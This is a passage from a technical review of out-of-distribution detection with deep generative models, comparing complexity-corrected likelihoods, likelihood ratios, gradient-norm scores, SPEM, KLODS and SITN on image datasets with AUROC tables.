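where b(x) is the model's negative log-likelihood and L(x) is the size of the compressed file, both in bits per dimension. The compressor has no knowledge of animals or vehicles, but smooth areas and low contrast shorten its files, much as they raise a flow's likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and file size across all the datasets was below −0.9. The trained model should predict familiar images better than the compressor does, which makes S negative. It should lose this advantage on unfamiliar images, whether they are simple or complex.

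The next table shows how greying an image changes both terms. The figures are invented for illustration, except for the 0.59 bits that the Glow model of Nalisnick's group assigned to a uniform grey image.

| Image | b | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, k = 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Photograph, k = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Photograph, k = 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Uniform grey | 0.59 | 0.1 | +0.49 |

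Halving the contrast halves the prediction errors of both the flow and the compressor, so both terms fall by one bit and S stays the same. At k = 0.125, the scaling rule would lower b to 0.5, but a flow trained on normal contrast may not predict such faint differences accurately enough to reach that value. The file keeps shrinking, so S rises. The file for a uniform picture is almost empty, and S becomes positive.

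Strong noise also raises S. The same Glow model assigned 15.8 bits per dimension to random pixel values, while a compressor uses slightly more than 8, so S is nearly +8.

### How well the complexity score holds up

Serrà and colleagues used the compressor FLIF to correct the likelihoods of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. This raised the AUROC from 8.3 to 95.0 for SVHN, from 2.4 to 100 for uniform images, and from 58.2 to 73.6 for CIFAR-100. However, they computed the in-distribution scores on training images instead of held-out ones. Schirrmeister and colleagues, who confirmed this with them in writing, consider the results not comparable with other work, because a model may fit its training images better than new images from the same source.

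In the original results with Glow, S separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 61.8, when it should have been 50. With PixelCNN++, that AUROC was only 51.4, but the AUROC for SVHN was still 92.9. Using training images therefore probably inflated the Glow result, but it does not explain all of the method's success.

Three other groups repeated the method on held-out images.

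| Test by | Model and compressor | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Same, plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà | Glow, FLIF | 95.0 | – | – |
| Yufeng Zhang | Glow, FLIF | 80.7 | 43.8 | – |
| Schirrmeister | Glow, PNG | 75.4 | 74.4 | 98.3 |
| Schirrmeister | PixelCNN++, PNG | 82.3 | 76.8 | 97.9 |
| Kim | Glow, PNG | 87.2 | 52.7 | 99.2 |
| Kim | ResFlow, PNG | 79.4 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

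*AUROC of the complexity score; the training set comes first in each pair.*

Yufeng Zhang and colleagues combined the compressor used by Serrà's group with the Glow checkpoint from Nalisnick's group. Their AUROC was 80.7 for SVHN but 50.9 for CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. They note that Serrà's group had changed Glow's padding and removed its normalisation layers, but they could not explain why the unmodified version did worse.

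The right-hand columns show a different weakness. A model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly by likelihood alone, and in most of these tests the correction makes detection worse. The score subtracts file size, L, from b with a fixed weight of one. CIFAR-10 photographs have a higher b than house numbers under this model, but their files are also larger. If L differs by more than b does, the subtraction reverses a correct ranking. When Kim trained ResFlow on MNIST and tested it on FashionMNIST, the correction also lowered the AUROC, from 97.9 to 34.1.

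Zhang and colleagues also tested the score on contrast-matched images. With their SVHN-trained Glow, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 to 0.12 raised the AUROC from 43.8 to 75.3. At this contrast, CIFAR-10 images have about the same log-likelihoods as SVHN images, so b no longer separates the two datasets on average. The improvement must come mainly from L, so the low-contrast CIFAR-10 images compress better than SVHN images of similar likelihood. The AUROC rose similarly for CIFAR-100, from 44.9 to 75.2, but hardly changed for CelebA at contrast 0.08, going from 83.1 to 81.4.

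The edit that defeats the typicality test thus leaves this score intact or improves it, but the score still depends on contrast. If the AUROC changes smoothly between k = 1 and k = 0.12, it passes through 50 at some factor in between, and someone trying to evade the detector could search for that factor.

Viviers and colleagues applied the complexity-corrected score to a VAE whose training emphasises semantic content, and counted corrupted images as OOD. On CIFAR-10-C, the score's AUROC averaged 57.2 and rose from 51.0 at severity 1 to 63.6 at severity 5. The choice of VAE may partly explain these weak results, since its designers wanted it to respond to content and not to image quality.

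### A background model trained on perturbed images

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train their own reference. In their view, background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit, cause the abnormal likelihoods. They randomly change some pixels of the training images and train a second model, p_b, on the result. The perturbation should destroy the objects but leave the general character of the background. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

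log p(x) − log p_b(x)

and a low value indicates an OOD image. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the objects count. The method has two settings to tune, as Serrà and colleagues note: the share of changed pixels and the strength of a penalty on large weights in the background model.

Ren and colleagues reached an AUROC of 93.1 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, according to Schirrmeister and colleagues, and tested no other pair of colour datasets. Kim repeated the method with flows, changing pixels with a probability of 20 percent, and got 85.1 with ResFlow and 84.8 with Glow on the same pair. When Kim trained the flows on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-10, ResFlow scored 96.4 and Glow 10.8. The plain likelihood scores above 99 with either flow, so a ratio can introduce a reversal that the likelihood alone does not show.

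### A reference model of general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the perturbed images with ordinary photographs. Their reference, p_g, is a model trained on a random million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small web pictures. They then continued training a copy of it on the ID images to get p_in, and scored images by

log p_in(x) − log p_g(x)

Both models have learned that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the effect of this on their likelihoods should cancel. The rest of what p_in has learned is specific to the ID images.

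| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Ratio to general Glow | Ratio to general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8 | 93.9 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 69.3 | 89.2 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10.3 | 87.4 | 18.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of nine pairs | | 61.3 | 85.7 | 53.2 |

*AUROC with Glow as the ID model, from Schirrmeister and colleagues.*

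Unlike the compressor, the general Glow does not worsen the SVHN-trained detector's performance. It averages 85.7, well above the 73.0 that the group measured with PNG as the reference.

In the last column, the two models have different architectures. PixelCNN++ predicts CIFAR-10 images much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller, so dividing by its likelihood penalises CIFAR-10 images more than SVHN images. In terms of the opening equation, KL(q‖r) is larger for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, relative to what Glow can achieve on each.

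The margin left after the cancellation is small on CIFAR-10. The general Glow scores 3.41 bits per dimension there, and the one that continued training on CIFAR-10 scores 3.36. This difference of 0.05 bits is less than a twentieth of SVHN's original lead of 1.075. On SVHN, the general Glow scores 2.34 and the one that continued training on SVHN scores 2.06. The wider margin of 0.28 bits is consistent with the SVHN-trained model's perfect scores.

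To widen the margin, the group used the general images a second time, as examples of what p_in should reject. For each general image x_g, they added the following term to the training loss:

−w · log sigmoid( [log p_g(x_g) − log p_in(x_g)] / T )

The sigmoid turns the log-ratio into a probability that the image is OOD, the temperature T = 1,000 keeps large log-ratios in a usable range, and w = 6,000 sets the term's weight. With this loss, the ratio's AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose to 98.6 against SVHN and to 84.5 against CIFAR-100. The AUROC of p_in's likelihood alone rose even more, from 8.8 to 95.5 against SVHN, so most of the correction was now in the model itself. The RealNVP that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to reject only CelebA did not learn to reject SVHN, which suggests that the variety of rejected images matters.

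The general images have to be collected, but they need not closely resemble the ID images. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was ID and three other types were OOD. The AUROC was 53.3 with the plain likelihood, 68.3 with web pictures as the general set, and 78.3 with scans of all four types as the general set.

### The last scale of Glow

Schirrmeister and colleagues' other correction needs no reference model. It uses the three parts of Glow's latent code, from fine (z₁) to coarse (z₃). The log-likelihood is a sum of one contribution from each scale:

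cᵢ(x) = log p(zᵢ) + log |det(∂yᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁)|

where hᵢ₋₁ is the input to scale i and yᵢ is its whole output, including the part that the next scale processes further. The detector uses only c₃, the contribution of the coarsest scale.

The reasoning is that the fine scales measure properties common to all photographs. Glow models trained on different datasets rank images almost identically by the full log-likelihood, but the average rank correlation between their values of c₃ was only 0.26. In another experiment, the group fixed an image's z₃ and adjusted z₁ and z₂ to maximise the likelihood. This blurred the picture, leaving only the overall shape. Removing fine detail can thus raise the likelihood a great deal without changing z₃.

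This score greatly improves detection of SVHN, as described earlier, and raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against LSUN from 69.3 to 82.8. Combining the two corrections, as a ratio of last-scale contributions, gave 83.6 against SVHN and 75.1 against LSUN, both worse than c₃ alone. The group had expected no gain, because c₃ already leaves out most of what the general model would cancel. Blur and faint noise should affect c₃ less than the full likelihood, since they mainly change fine detail. Changing the contrast alters shapes at every scale, so there is less reason to expect c₃ to be robust to it.

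### How much contrast a ratio removes

The Gaussian model used earlier for noise and blur shows when a ratio stops depending on contrast. The calculation is this reference's own. Let the trained model assign variance S to a wave's coefficient and the reference assign it variance S_r. Greying an ID image by k raises the average log-likelihood under the trained model by (1 − k²)/2 nats per coefficient. It raises the log-ratio by

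(1 − S/S_r) · (1 − k²)/2

The ratio therefore keeps a share 1 − S/S_r of the original effect. If the reference comes from images with added white noise of variance 100, S_r is S + 100. At low frequencies, where S might be 10,000, the share is 1 percent. For fine detail with S = 25, it is 80 percent, because most of the reference variance there is noise, and smoothing the image raises the reference likelihood only a little. If the reference is instead a model of general photographs whose variance for this detail is 10 percent above S, the share is only 9 percent.

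Ren and colleagues' perturbation may cancel the entropy better than this, because it leaves most pixels unchanged. A flexible background model can learn to make sharp predictions for those pixels while allowing for occasional random values. Even if the entropy cancels, contrast can still affect the score, because the edit also changes the two divergences.

There is little direct evidence from trained models. Zhang and colleagues state that contrast changes can affect likelihood ratios, but they tested the complexity score, which they regard as covering Ren's ratio. Schirrmeister and colleagues ranked 120,000 web pictures with their CIFAR-10 models and examined the 12 highest-scoring for each method. With the plain likelihood, the top pictures were uniform. With the ratio to the general Glow, they included some birds and planes, but most were simple and many were blue. Schirrmeister and colleagues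 concluded that the ratio is still sensitive to surface features such as overall colour. With the outlier loss, the top pictures mostly resembled CIFAR-10 images.

### Adding the gradient norm

Viviers and colleagues wanted a detector that flags every kind of corruption, so they did not try to cancel the effect of smoothness. Their normalized score distance (NSD) measures how unusual an image is in two respects:

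NSD(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |g(x) − μ_T| / σ_T

Here g(x) is the gradient-norm score, the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from ID images. Dividing by σ puts the two parts on the same scale, and the absolute values make deviations in either direction count.

The gradient norm score treats a steep slope in the density as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, because a narrow peak can have high density but contain little probability. Used alone, the score fails in cases that the likelihood handles correctly.

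| Corruption | Score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Gradient norm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | NSD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | Gradient norm | 55.4 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Gaussian blur | NSD | 48.7 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| Contrast | Gradient norm | 60.4 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 77.7 | 91.2 |
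| Contrast | NSD | 49.6 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 91.0 |

*AUROC for Glow on CIFAR-10-C, from Viviers and colleagues. The plain likelihood scores 100 on this noise and below 50 on blur and low contrast.*

The scales in a flow's coupling layers offer a likely explanation. As in the patch example, a scale of 1/σ for errors of typical size σ contributes −ln σ to the log-likelihood. For an error e, the derivative with respect to the pixel is −e/σ², typically about 1/σ in size. Smooth or low-contrast images have a small σ, so their density is high and steep, while noisy images have a large σ and a low, nearly flat density. A detector that flags low densities therefore catches noise but misses blur, and one that flags steep slopes does the reverse.

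In this account the two scores carry much the same information, but in opposite directions. It is therefore unclear how much the gradient adds, since the first half of NSD alone already flags likelihoods that are too high. That half is the typicality test for a single image, divided by σ_L. The published comparison tests two one-sided scores against their two-sided sum, so it does not separate the benefit of the absolute values from that of the gradient.

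Viviers and colleagues also combined NSD with CovariateFlow, their flow that models only an image's fine detail x_H, given its smooth part x_L. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel separates the two parts, and the log-likelihood is

log p(x_H | x_L) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx_H)|

The networks in the flow's 16 coupling layers receive x_L as an extra input, so they can learn, for example, how much grain is typical in dark and bright areas. The flow does not have to model the objects themselves, and it has fewer than a million parameters.

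| Flow and score | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet200-C |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7 | 36.2 |
| Glow, gradient norm | 41.6 | 51.0 |
| Glow, NSD | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 58.3 | 25.5 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient norm | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 74.9 | 72.3 |

*Average AUROC over all corruptions and severities, with corrupted images counted as OOD.*

NSD beats both of its components with either flow on either dataset. CovariateFlow outperforms Glow mainly on blur and low contrast. At severity 5, NSD with CovariateFlow reaches 89.4 for Gaussian blur and 95.9 for contrast.

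Mild damage remains hard to detect. For Gaussian blur at severity 1, NSD performs at chance with both flows. Even over all severities, CovariateFlow has a false-positive rate of 61.7 percent on CIFAR-10-C when the threshold is set for a true-positive rate of 95 percent. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the network for every image, which takes time and memory. Someone who expects only noise does better with the plain likelihood, as Viviers and colleagues recommend.

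### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim changes the image instead of the score. In the experiment described earlier, adding noise only to SVHN images removed their advantage over CIFAR-10. That test relied on an oracle, since it used the knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. The 2026 method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), replaces this knowledge with an estimate:

1. Pass every ID training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting features in a memory bank. Unusually large feature values are cut off at the 90th percentile.
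2. Compute the features of the test image in the same way, and find their highest cosine similarity λ to any entry in the bank.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, where α is 0.4 for ResFlow.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score, and flag low values.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with λ = 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels. An image with λ = 0.6 receives four times as much, about 41 levels. Where the noise is much larger than the image's own detail, this fourfold difference adds about two bits of entropy per dimension to the less familiar image, nearly twice SVHN's original lead.

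Kim proves a lower bound on the resulting gap. Let p*′ and q′ be the ID and OOD distributions after the noise, with noise strengths σ_p and σ_q. Then

E_p*′[log p(x)] − E_q′[log p(x)] ≥ (d/2) ln(A/B) − KL(p*′‖p)

A = e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πe · exp(E[ln σ_q²])

B = 2πe · (∏ (νᵢ + E[σ_p²]))^(1/d)

The νᵢ are the eigenvalues of the ID images' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. A comes from a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy OOD images, and B from an upper limit on that of the noisy ID images. Stronger noise on OOD images raises the bound through A. Noise on ID images lowers it through B, and can also increase KL(p*′‖p) because the flow was not trained on such noisy images. The theorem does not limit this KL term, so the bound need not be positive. The proof also assumes that the noise strength is independent of the image, whereas in SPEM it depends on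 the image.

Kim tested the method on ten pairs of datasets, eight of which are in the table. On the other two, SVHN with CIFAR-100 and SVHN with CelebA, every scoring method in the table gets above 94.

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Ren's ratio | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity λ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 85.1 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 2.8 | 79.5 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
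| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6 | 44.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 70.2 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9 | 8.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

*AUROC with ResFlow, from Kim.*

SPEM avoids the reversals that affect the other corrections, and with Glow it reaches 97.7 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. However, the last column shows that ranking images by λ alone, without a generative model, does as well as SPEM or better on nine of the ten pairs. Kim does not claim that SPEM surpasses this ranking.

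### What the similarity measure contributes

In the "noise only" version, Kim discards the test image after computing λ and gives the flow only Gaussian noise of the corresponding strength. The detector works as well as before or better on almost every pair. Kim takes this as evidence that entropy, not content, governs a flow's likelihoods. The noise contains no information about the image beyond λ, so the flow merely converts λ into a log-likelihood. This version's high scores are therefore evidence for the ResNet features, not for the density model.

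To test whether the flow adds anything, Kim replaced the real similarities with random ones that separated the two sources only moderately. With a ResFlow trained on SVHN, λ alone then had an AUROC of about 76, while SPEM reached 81.6 against CIFAR-10, 81.9 against CIFAR-100 and 78.5 against CelebA, so the flow does contribute in this setting. However, the plain likelihood scores at least 99.5 on all three pairs, so when the similarity measure is unreliable, the added noise removes most of the likelihood's nearly perfect separation.

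SPEM's performance also depends on how the features are extracted. Without the cut-off for large feature values, its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN falls from 93.6 to 84.7 with ResFlow, and from 86.6 to 75.7 with Glow. A standard detector that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours among the ResNet features scores 86.7 on the same pair. A larger classifier does not always help. For FashionMNIST against MNIST with ResFlow, the AUROC is 96.4 with ResNet-50, 86.2 with ResNet-101 and 92.1 with ResNet-152.

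On corrupted digits, SPEM again scores close to its similarity measure, λ, used alone. With MNIST as the ID set and MNIST-C as OOD, both score above 99.9 for fog and impulse noise, but only about 62 for rotated digits and 70 for shifted ones. SPEM's largest gain over λ is 0.9 points, for brightness, and its largest loss is 2.0 points, for rescaled digits. Contrast matching should have little direct effect on SPEM's likelihoods when the added noise is much stronger than the image's own fine detail. To defeat SPEM, an edit would instead have to make the image's ResNet features resemble those in the memory bank.

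## Tests on latent codes and densities over learned features

Contrast matching lines up two histograms of log-likelihoods, but the log-likelihood is one number computed from 3,072 pixel values, and the images can still differ in every other respect. A flow cannot remove those differences, because it is invertible. If p_X and q_X are the distributions of ID and OOD images, and p_Z and q_Z are the distributions of their latent codes, then

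KL(q_X‖p_X) = KL(q_Z‖p_Z)

Yufeng Zhang and colleagues, whose contrast-matched images defeated the typicality test, base their detector on this identity. Training brings the ID codes close to a standard Gaussian, so the codes of OOD images that differ strongly from ID images should be far from it, whether the OOD images have higher, lower or equal likelihoods.

This conclusion is immediate for a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The KL divergence does not obey it and also depends on the order of the two distributions, so the group proved substitute bounds for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. For example, if the divergence between two Gaussians is at most 0.5 nats in one direction, it is at most 1.73 nats in the other.

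The divergence from a standard Gaussian is the dependence between the entries of a code plus the sum of each entry's own deviation from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In all the group's experiments, the entries were more strongly correlated for OOD images than for ID images. Such correlations do not affect the average latent log-density. For example, two entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 have the same average log-density as two independent ones, but their divergence from the standard Gaussian is −½ ln(1 − 0.3²), or 0.047 nats. In a code with 384 such pairs, this adds up to 18 nats.

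### Fitting a Gaussian to the codes

The detector, KLODS, processes a batch of m images as follows:

1. Encode each image with Glow and keep only the coarsest part of the code, a block of 4 × 4 positions with 48 channels.
2. If the model's latent Gaussian has a learned mean and variance, rescale the code so that the target is a standard Gaussian.
3. Split each code into its 48 channels, each a vector of 16 numbers.
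4. Pool the 48m vectors and compute their mean μ̃ and covariance matrix Σ̃.
5. Flag the batch if the following score exceeds a threshold.

c = ½ (Tr Σ̃ − ln |Σ̃| + μ̃ᵀμ̃ − 16)

This is the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the measured mean and covariance to the standard one. A direction in which the vectors have variance v contributes ½(v − 1 − ln v), which is zero at v = 1 and positive otherwise. The score therefore rises when the codes are too tightly bunched, too spread out, correlated or off-centre.

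Without the split, a batch would need more than 768 images, because otherwise the covariance matrix of their 768-dimensional vectors would have a determinant of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. With the split, even a single image supplies 48 vectors in 16 dimensions. Splitting by position instead gives 16 vectors in 48 dimensions, but this worked less well. Zhang and colleagues explain that neighbouring positions tend to be correlated in a similar way in every channel, so pooling the channels preserves the correlation. Correlations between channels vary, and opposite ones cancel when the vectors are pooled.

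A calculation made for this reference shows why single images remain difficult. Even if the ID codes are perfectly Gaussian, estimating 16 means and 136 variances and covariances from a single image's 48 vectors gives an average score of about 1.8 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. For a batch of ten images, the average is 0.16 and the standard deviation is about 0.02. If OOD vectors had a variance of 0.8 in every direction, their score would be higher by less than one standard deviation for a single image and by about ten standard deviations for the batch.

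### Results on matched images

| Glow trained on | OOD images | Contrast factor k | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 1 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 72.4 | 84.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 1 | 82.2 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.3 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
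| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 99.3 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1 | 91.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.0 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |

*AUROC of KLODS, from Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet32 contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.*

Doubling SVHN's contrast makes the house numbers easier for KLODS to detect, although it drops the typicality test below chance. Lowering contrast makes detection harder for every pair in the table. The shape of the score may contribute to this asymmetry. Real codes don't scale this simply, but if doubling the contrast doubled every entry of a code with variance 1, and halving it halved them, each direction would contribute 0.81 nats in the first case and only 0.32 in the second.

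The clearest weakness of KLODS is on ImageNet32 at contrast 0.3, where its AUROC rises only from 68.2 with batches of two to 74.3 with batches of ten. This does not fit the group's summary that the method is very strong on all group problems. KLODS also scores lower than the typicality test on unedited ImageNet32 in batches of five, at 90.0 against 99.2.

KLODS also withstands the group's other manipulations. When OOD codes were rescaled to the typical radius, it needed about five more images per batch on the CIFAR-10 problems and no more on the others. With batches of five, KLODS scored 98.2 on the equal mixture of SVHN and CelebA, which the typicality test had missed because of the mixture's average likelihood.

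Single-image detection is much weaker at low contrast. With a Glow trained on SVHN, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 to 0.12 lowered the AUROC from 98.9 to 72.5, slightly below the complexity score's 75.3. Reducing the contrast of CelebA to 0.08 lowered it from 100 to 82.2. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 82.6 for single unedited images from SVHN and only 54.1 for those from CIFAR-100.

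### Where the guarantee stops

The divergence identity applies to the whole latent code, but KLODS uses only the last quarter of it. Discarding entries can reduce the divergence but never increase it, and pooling the channels can hide more differences. A large divergence between two sources of images therefore does not guarantee a large KLODS score.

The score also treats the codes as Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a multivariate Shapiro–Wilk test on the codes of 2,000 images from each dataset. The ID codes passed under every model, as did SVHN's codes under the CIFAR-10 model (p = 0.25). CIFAR-10's codes failed under the SVHN model (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷), but passed when the images' contrast was reduced to 0.12 (p = 0.88). The group expected the codes of OOD images to look Gaussian whenever those images vary about as much as the ID images or less, but ImageNet32 at contrast 0.07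 is an exception under the SVHN model. The method does not depend on a good fit, because the Gaussian has the smallest divergence from the standard Gaussian among all distributions with a given mean and covariance. For large samples, c is therefore a lower bound on the true value.

A poor generative model causes more trouble, because distance from the standard Gaussian is less informative when the ID codes do not follow that distribution. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the method reached only about 70 with batches of 200 images. The group blames the CIFAR-10 model, whose samples do not look like meaningful pictures, and argues that a failed model should not be expected to detect well. However, the same model easily separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, so it has failed only partly, and a user may have no better one. A score based on the spread of the correlations between code entries exceeded 90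 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with batches of 250.

The identity does not hold for VAEs because their encoders are not invertible. The unsplit version of the score still worked on the small VAEs tested when batches were large enough. With a VAE trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 at contrast 0.4 gave an AUROC of 77.6 in batches of 10 and 99.7 in batches of 25. Autoregressive models have no independent latent code to test.

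All these edits targeted the likelihood rather than c. Someone who knew the detector could minimize c by shifting and mixing the OOD codes until their pooled mean was 0 and their covariance was the identity, then decode them. It is unclear whether the decoded images would still look like house numbers. The group fitted a Gaussian to the codes of NotMNIST letters under the CIFAR-10 model, and new codes drawn from it decoded into blurred letters. The mean and covariance therefore contain much of the information that distinguishes the letters from CIFAR-10 images, so an edit that removed both might also make the letters unrecognizable.

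### One code as 3,072 measurements

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues published Signal in the Noise (SITN), a single-image test that uses the full code. SITN obtains the code by reversing the flow-matching models introduced earlier. If the code came from a standard Gaussian, its 3,072 entries would behave like independent draws from a one-dimensional bell curve, and ordinary goodness-of-fit statistics could check whether they do.

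The Anderson–Darling statistic checks the distribution of the entries. With the D entries sorted from smallest to largest, and Φ the share of a standard Gaussian below a given value, it is

S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

A wrong mean, a wrong variance or a distorted shape raises it, and the logarithms give the tails extra weight.

This statistic ignores the order of the entries, so SITN adds a check for patterns among them. A Fourier transform gives the power at each frequency of the code, and S_CV is the standard deviation of these powers divided by their mean. For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal, so S_CV is 1. Repeating patterns concentrate power at a few frequencies and raise S_CV above 1. Multiplying the whole code by a constant does not change S_CV, so only the Anderson–Darling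 part can detect codes that are merely too small or too large.

For each of its two statistics, SITN computes the share of held-out ID images with a lower value, and it uses the larger share as its score. Bomatter and colleagues trained separate models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. They compared SITN with the single-image typicality test and density of states estimation (DoSE), which estimates how common an image's log-likelihood, latent term and volume term are among training images.

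| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 67.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 98.6 |

*AUROC for single images, from Bomatter and colleagues.*

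Of the pairs in this comparison, CIFAR-10 and CelebA have the most closely matched likelihoods. The likelihood separates the two datasets no better than chance, and typicality and DoSE do worse than chance, so SITN's modest score of 67.1 must come from information that the likelihood does not contain. The experimenters shrank CelebA images to CIFAR-10's size because enlarging CIFAR-10 images instead makes the problem artificially easy. An earlier diffusion-based detector had an AUROC of 99.9 on this pair with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but 50.2 with shrunken CelebA images.

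The group also tested SITN on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, counting corrupted images as OOD.

| Corruption | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 69 | 70 | 60 |
| Fog | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 58 | 72 | 73 |
| Gaussian blur | 68 | 82 | 75 |
| Motion blur | 53 | 65 | 90 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| JPEG compression | 44 | 65 | 97 |
| Pixelation | 57 | 59 | 95 |
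| Average of all 19 | 69 | 78 | 85 |

*AUROC with all severities pooled, from Bomatter and colleagues.*

SITN has the best average, and unlike the two likelihood-based methods, it never falls below chance. But contrast is its weakest corruption, and both of those methods detect contrast changes better. SITN is also worse on noise than the plain likelihood. It does best on corruptions that leave regular traces, such as the block edges of JPEG compression.

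In principle, a shrunken code should be easy to detect, since the standard deviation of 3,072 Gaussian draws varies by only about 1.3 percent. The model's treatment of flat areas may explain the poor result on contrast. Bomatter and colleagues found that large uniform backgrounds leave visible patches in the code even for genuine CIFAR-10 images. Some held-out ID images therefore have very unusual codes, and a greyed photograph's score stands out only if its code is more unusual than theirs.

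SITN has a weaker theoretical guarantee than its results might suggest. A reversible flow maps a region of tiny probability to another region of tiny probability, but the second region can lie anywhere, including among codes that pass both tests. Each test checks one property that Gaussian noise must have and cannot rule out other deviations.

The method's proven control of false alarms is also loose at realistic sample sizes. With n held-out ID images, a nominal false-alarm rate α and a confidence level of 1 − δ, the group proves that the actual rate is at most

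α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

For n = 5,000, α = 5 percent and δ = 0.05, this comes to 19.6 percent. In the experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the nominal one.

### Densities over a classifier's features

Another approach is to fit the density to learned features instead of pixels. Kirichenko's flows had already detected unfamiliar images much better from EfficientNet features than from pixels. Järve and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a stronger density model would make such a detector competitive. They took ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark, each trained on the ID images, and fitted a diffusion model to the penultimate-layer activations. Following a deterministic path from a feature vector to Gaussian noise gives the vector's log-likelihood, log p₀. They also tried the log-density of the path's endpoint alone, log p_T, which omits the volume change along the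 path.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p₀ | 87.3 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| log p_T | 89.4 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Simple Gaussian | 69.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| Best of six baselines | 90.6 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 93.9 |

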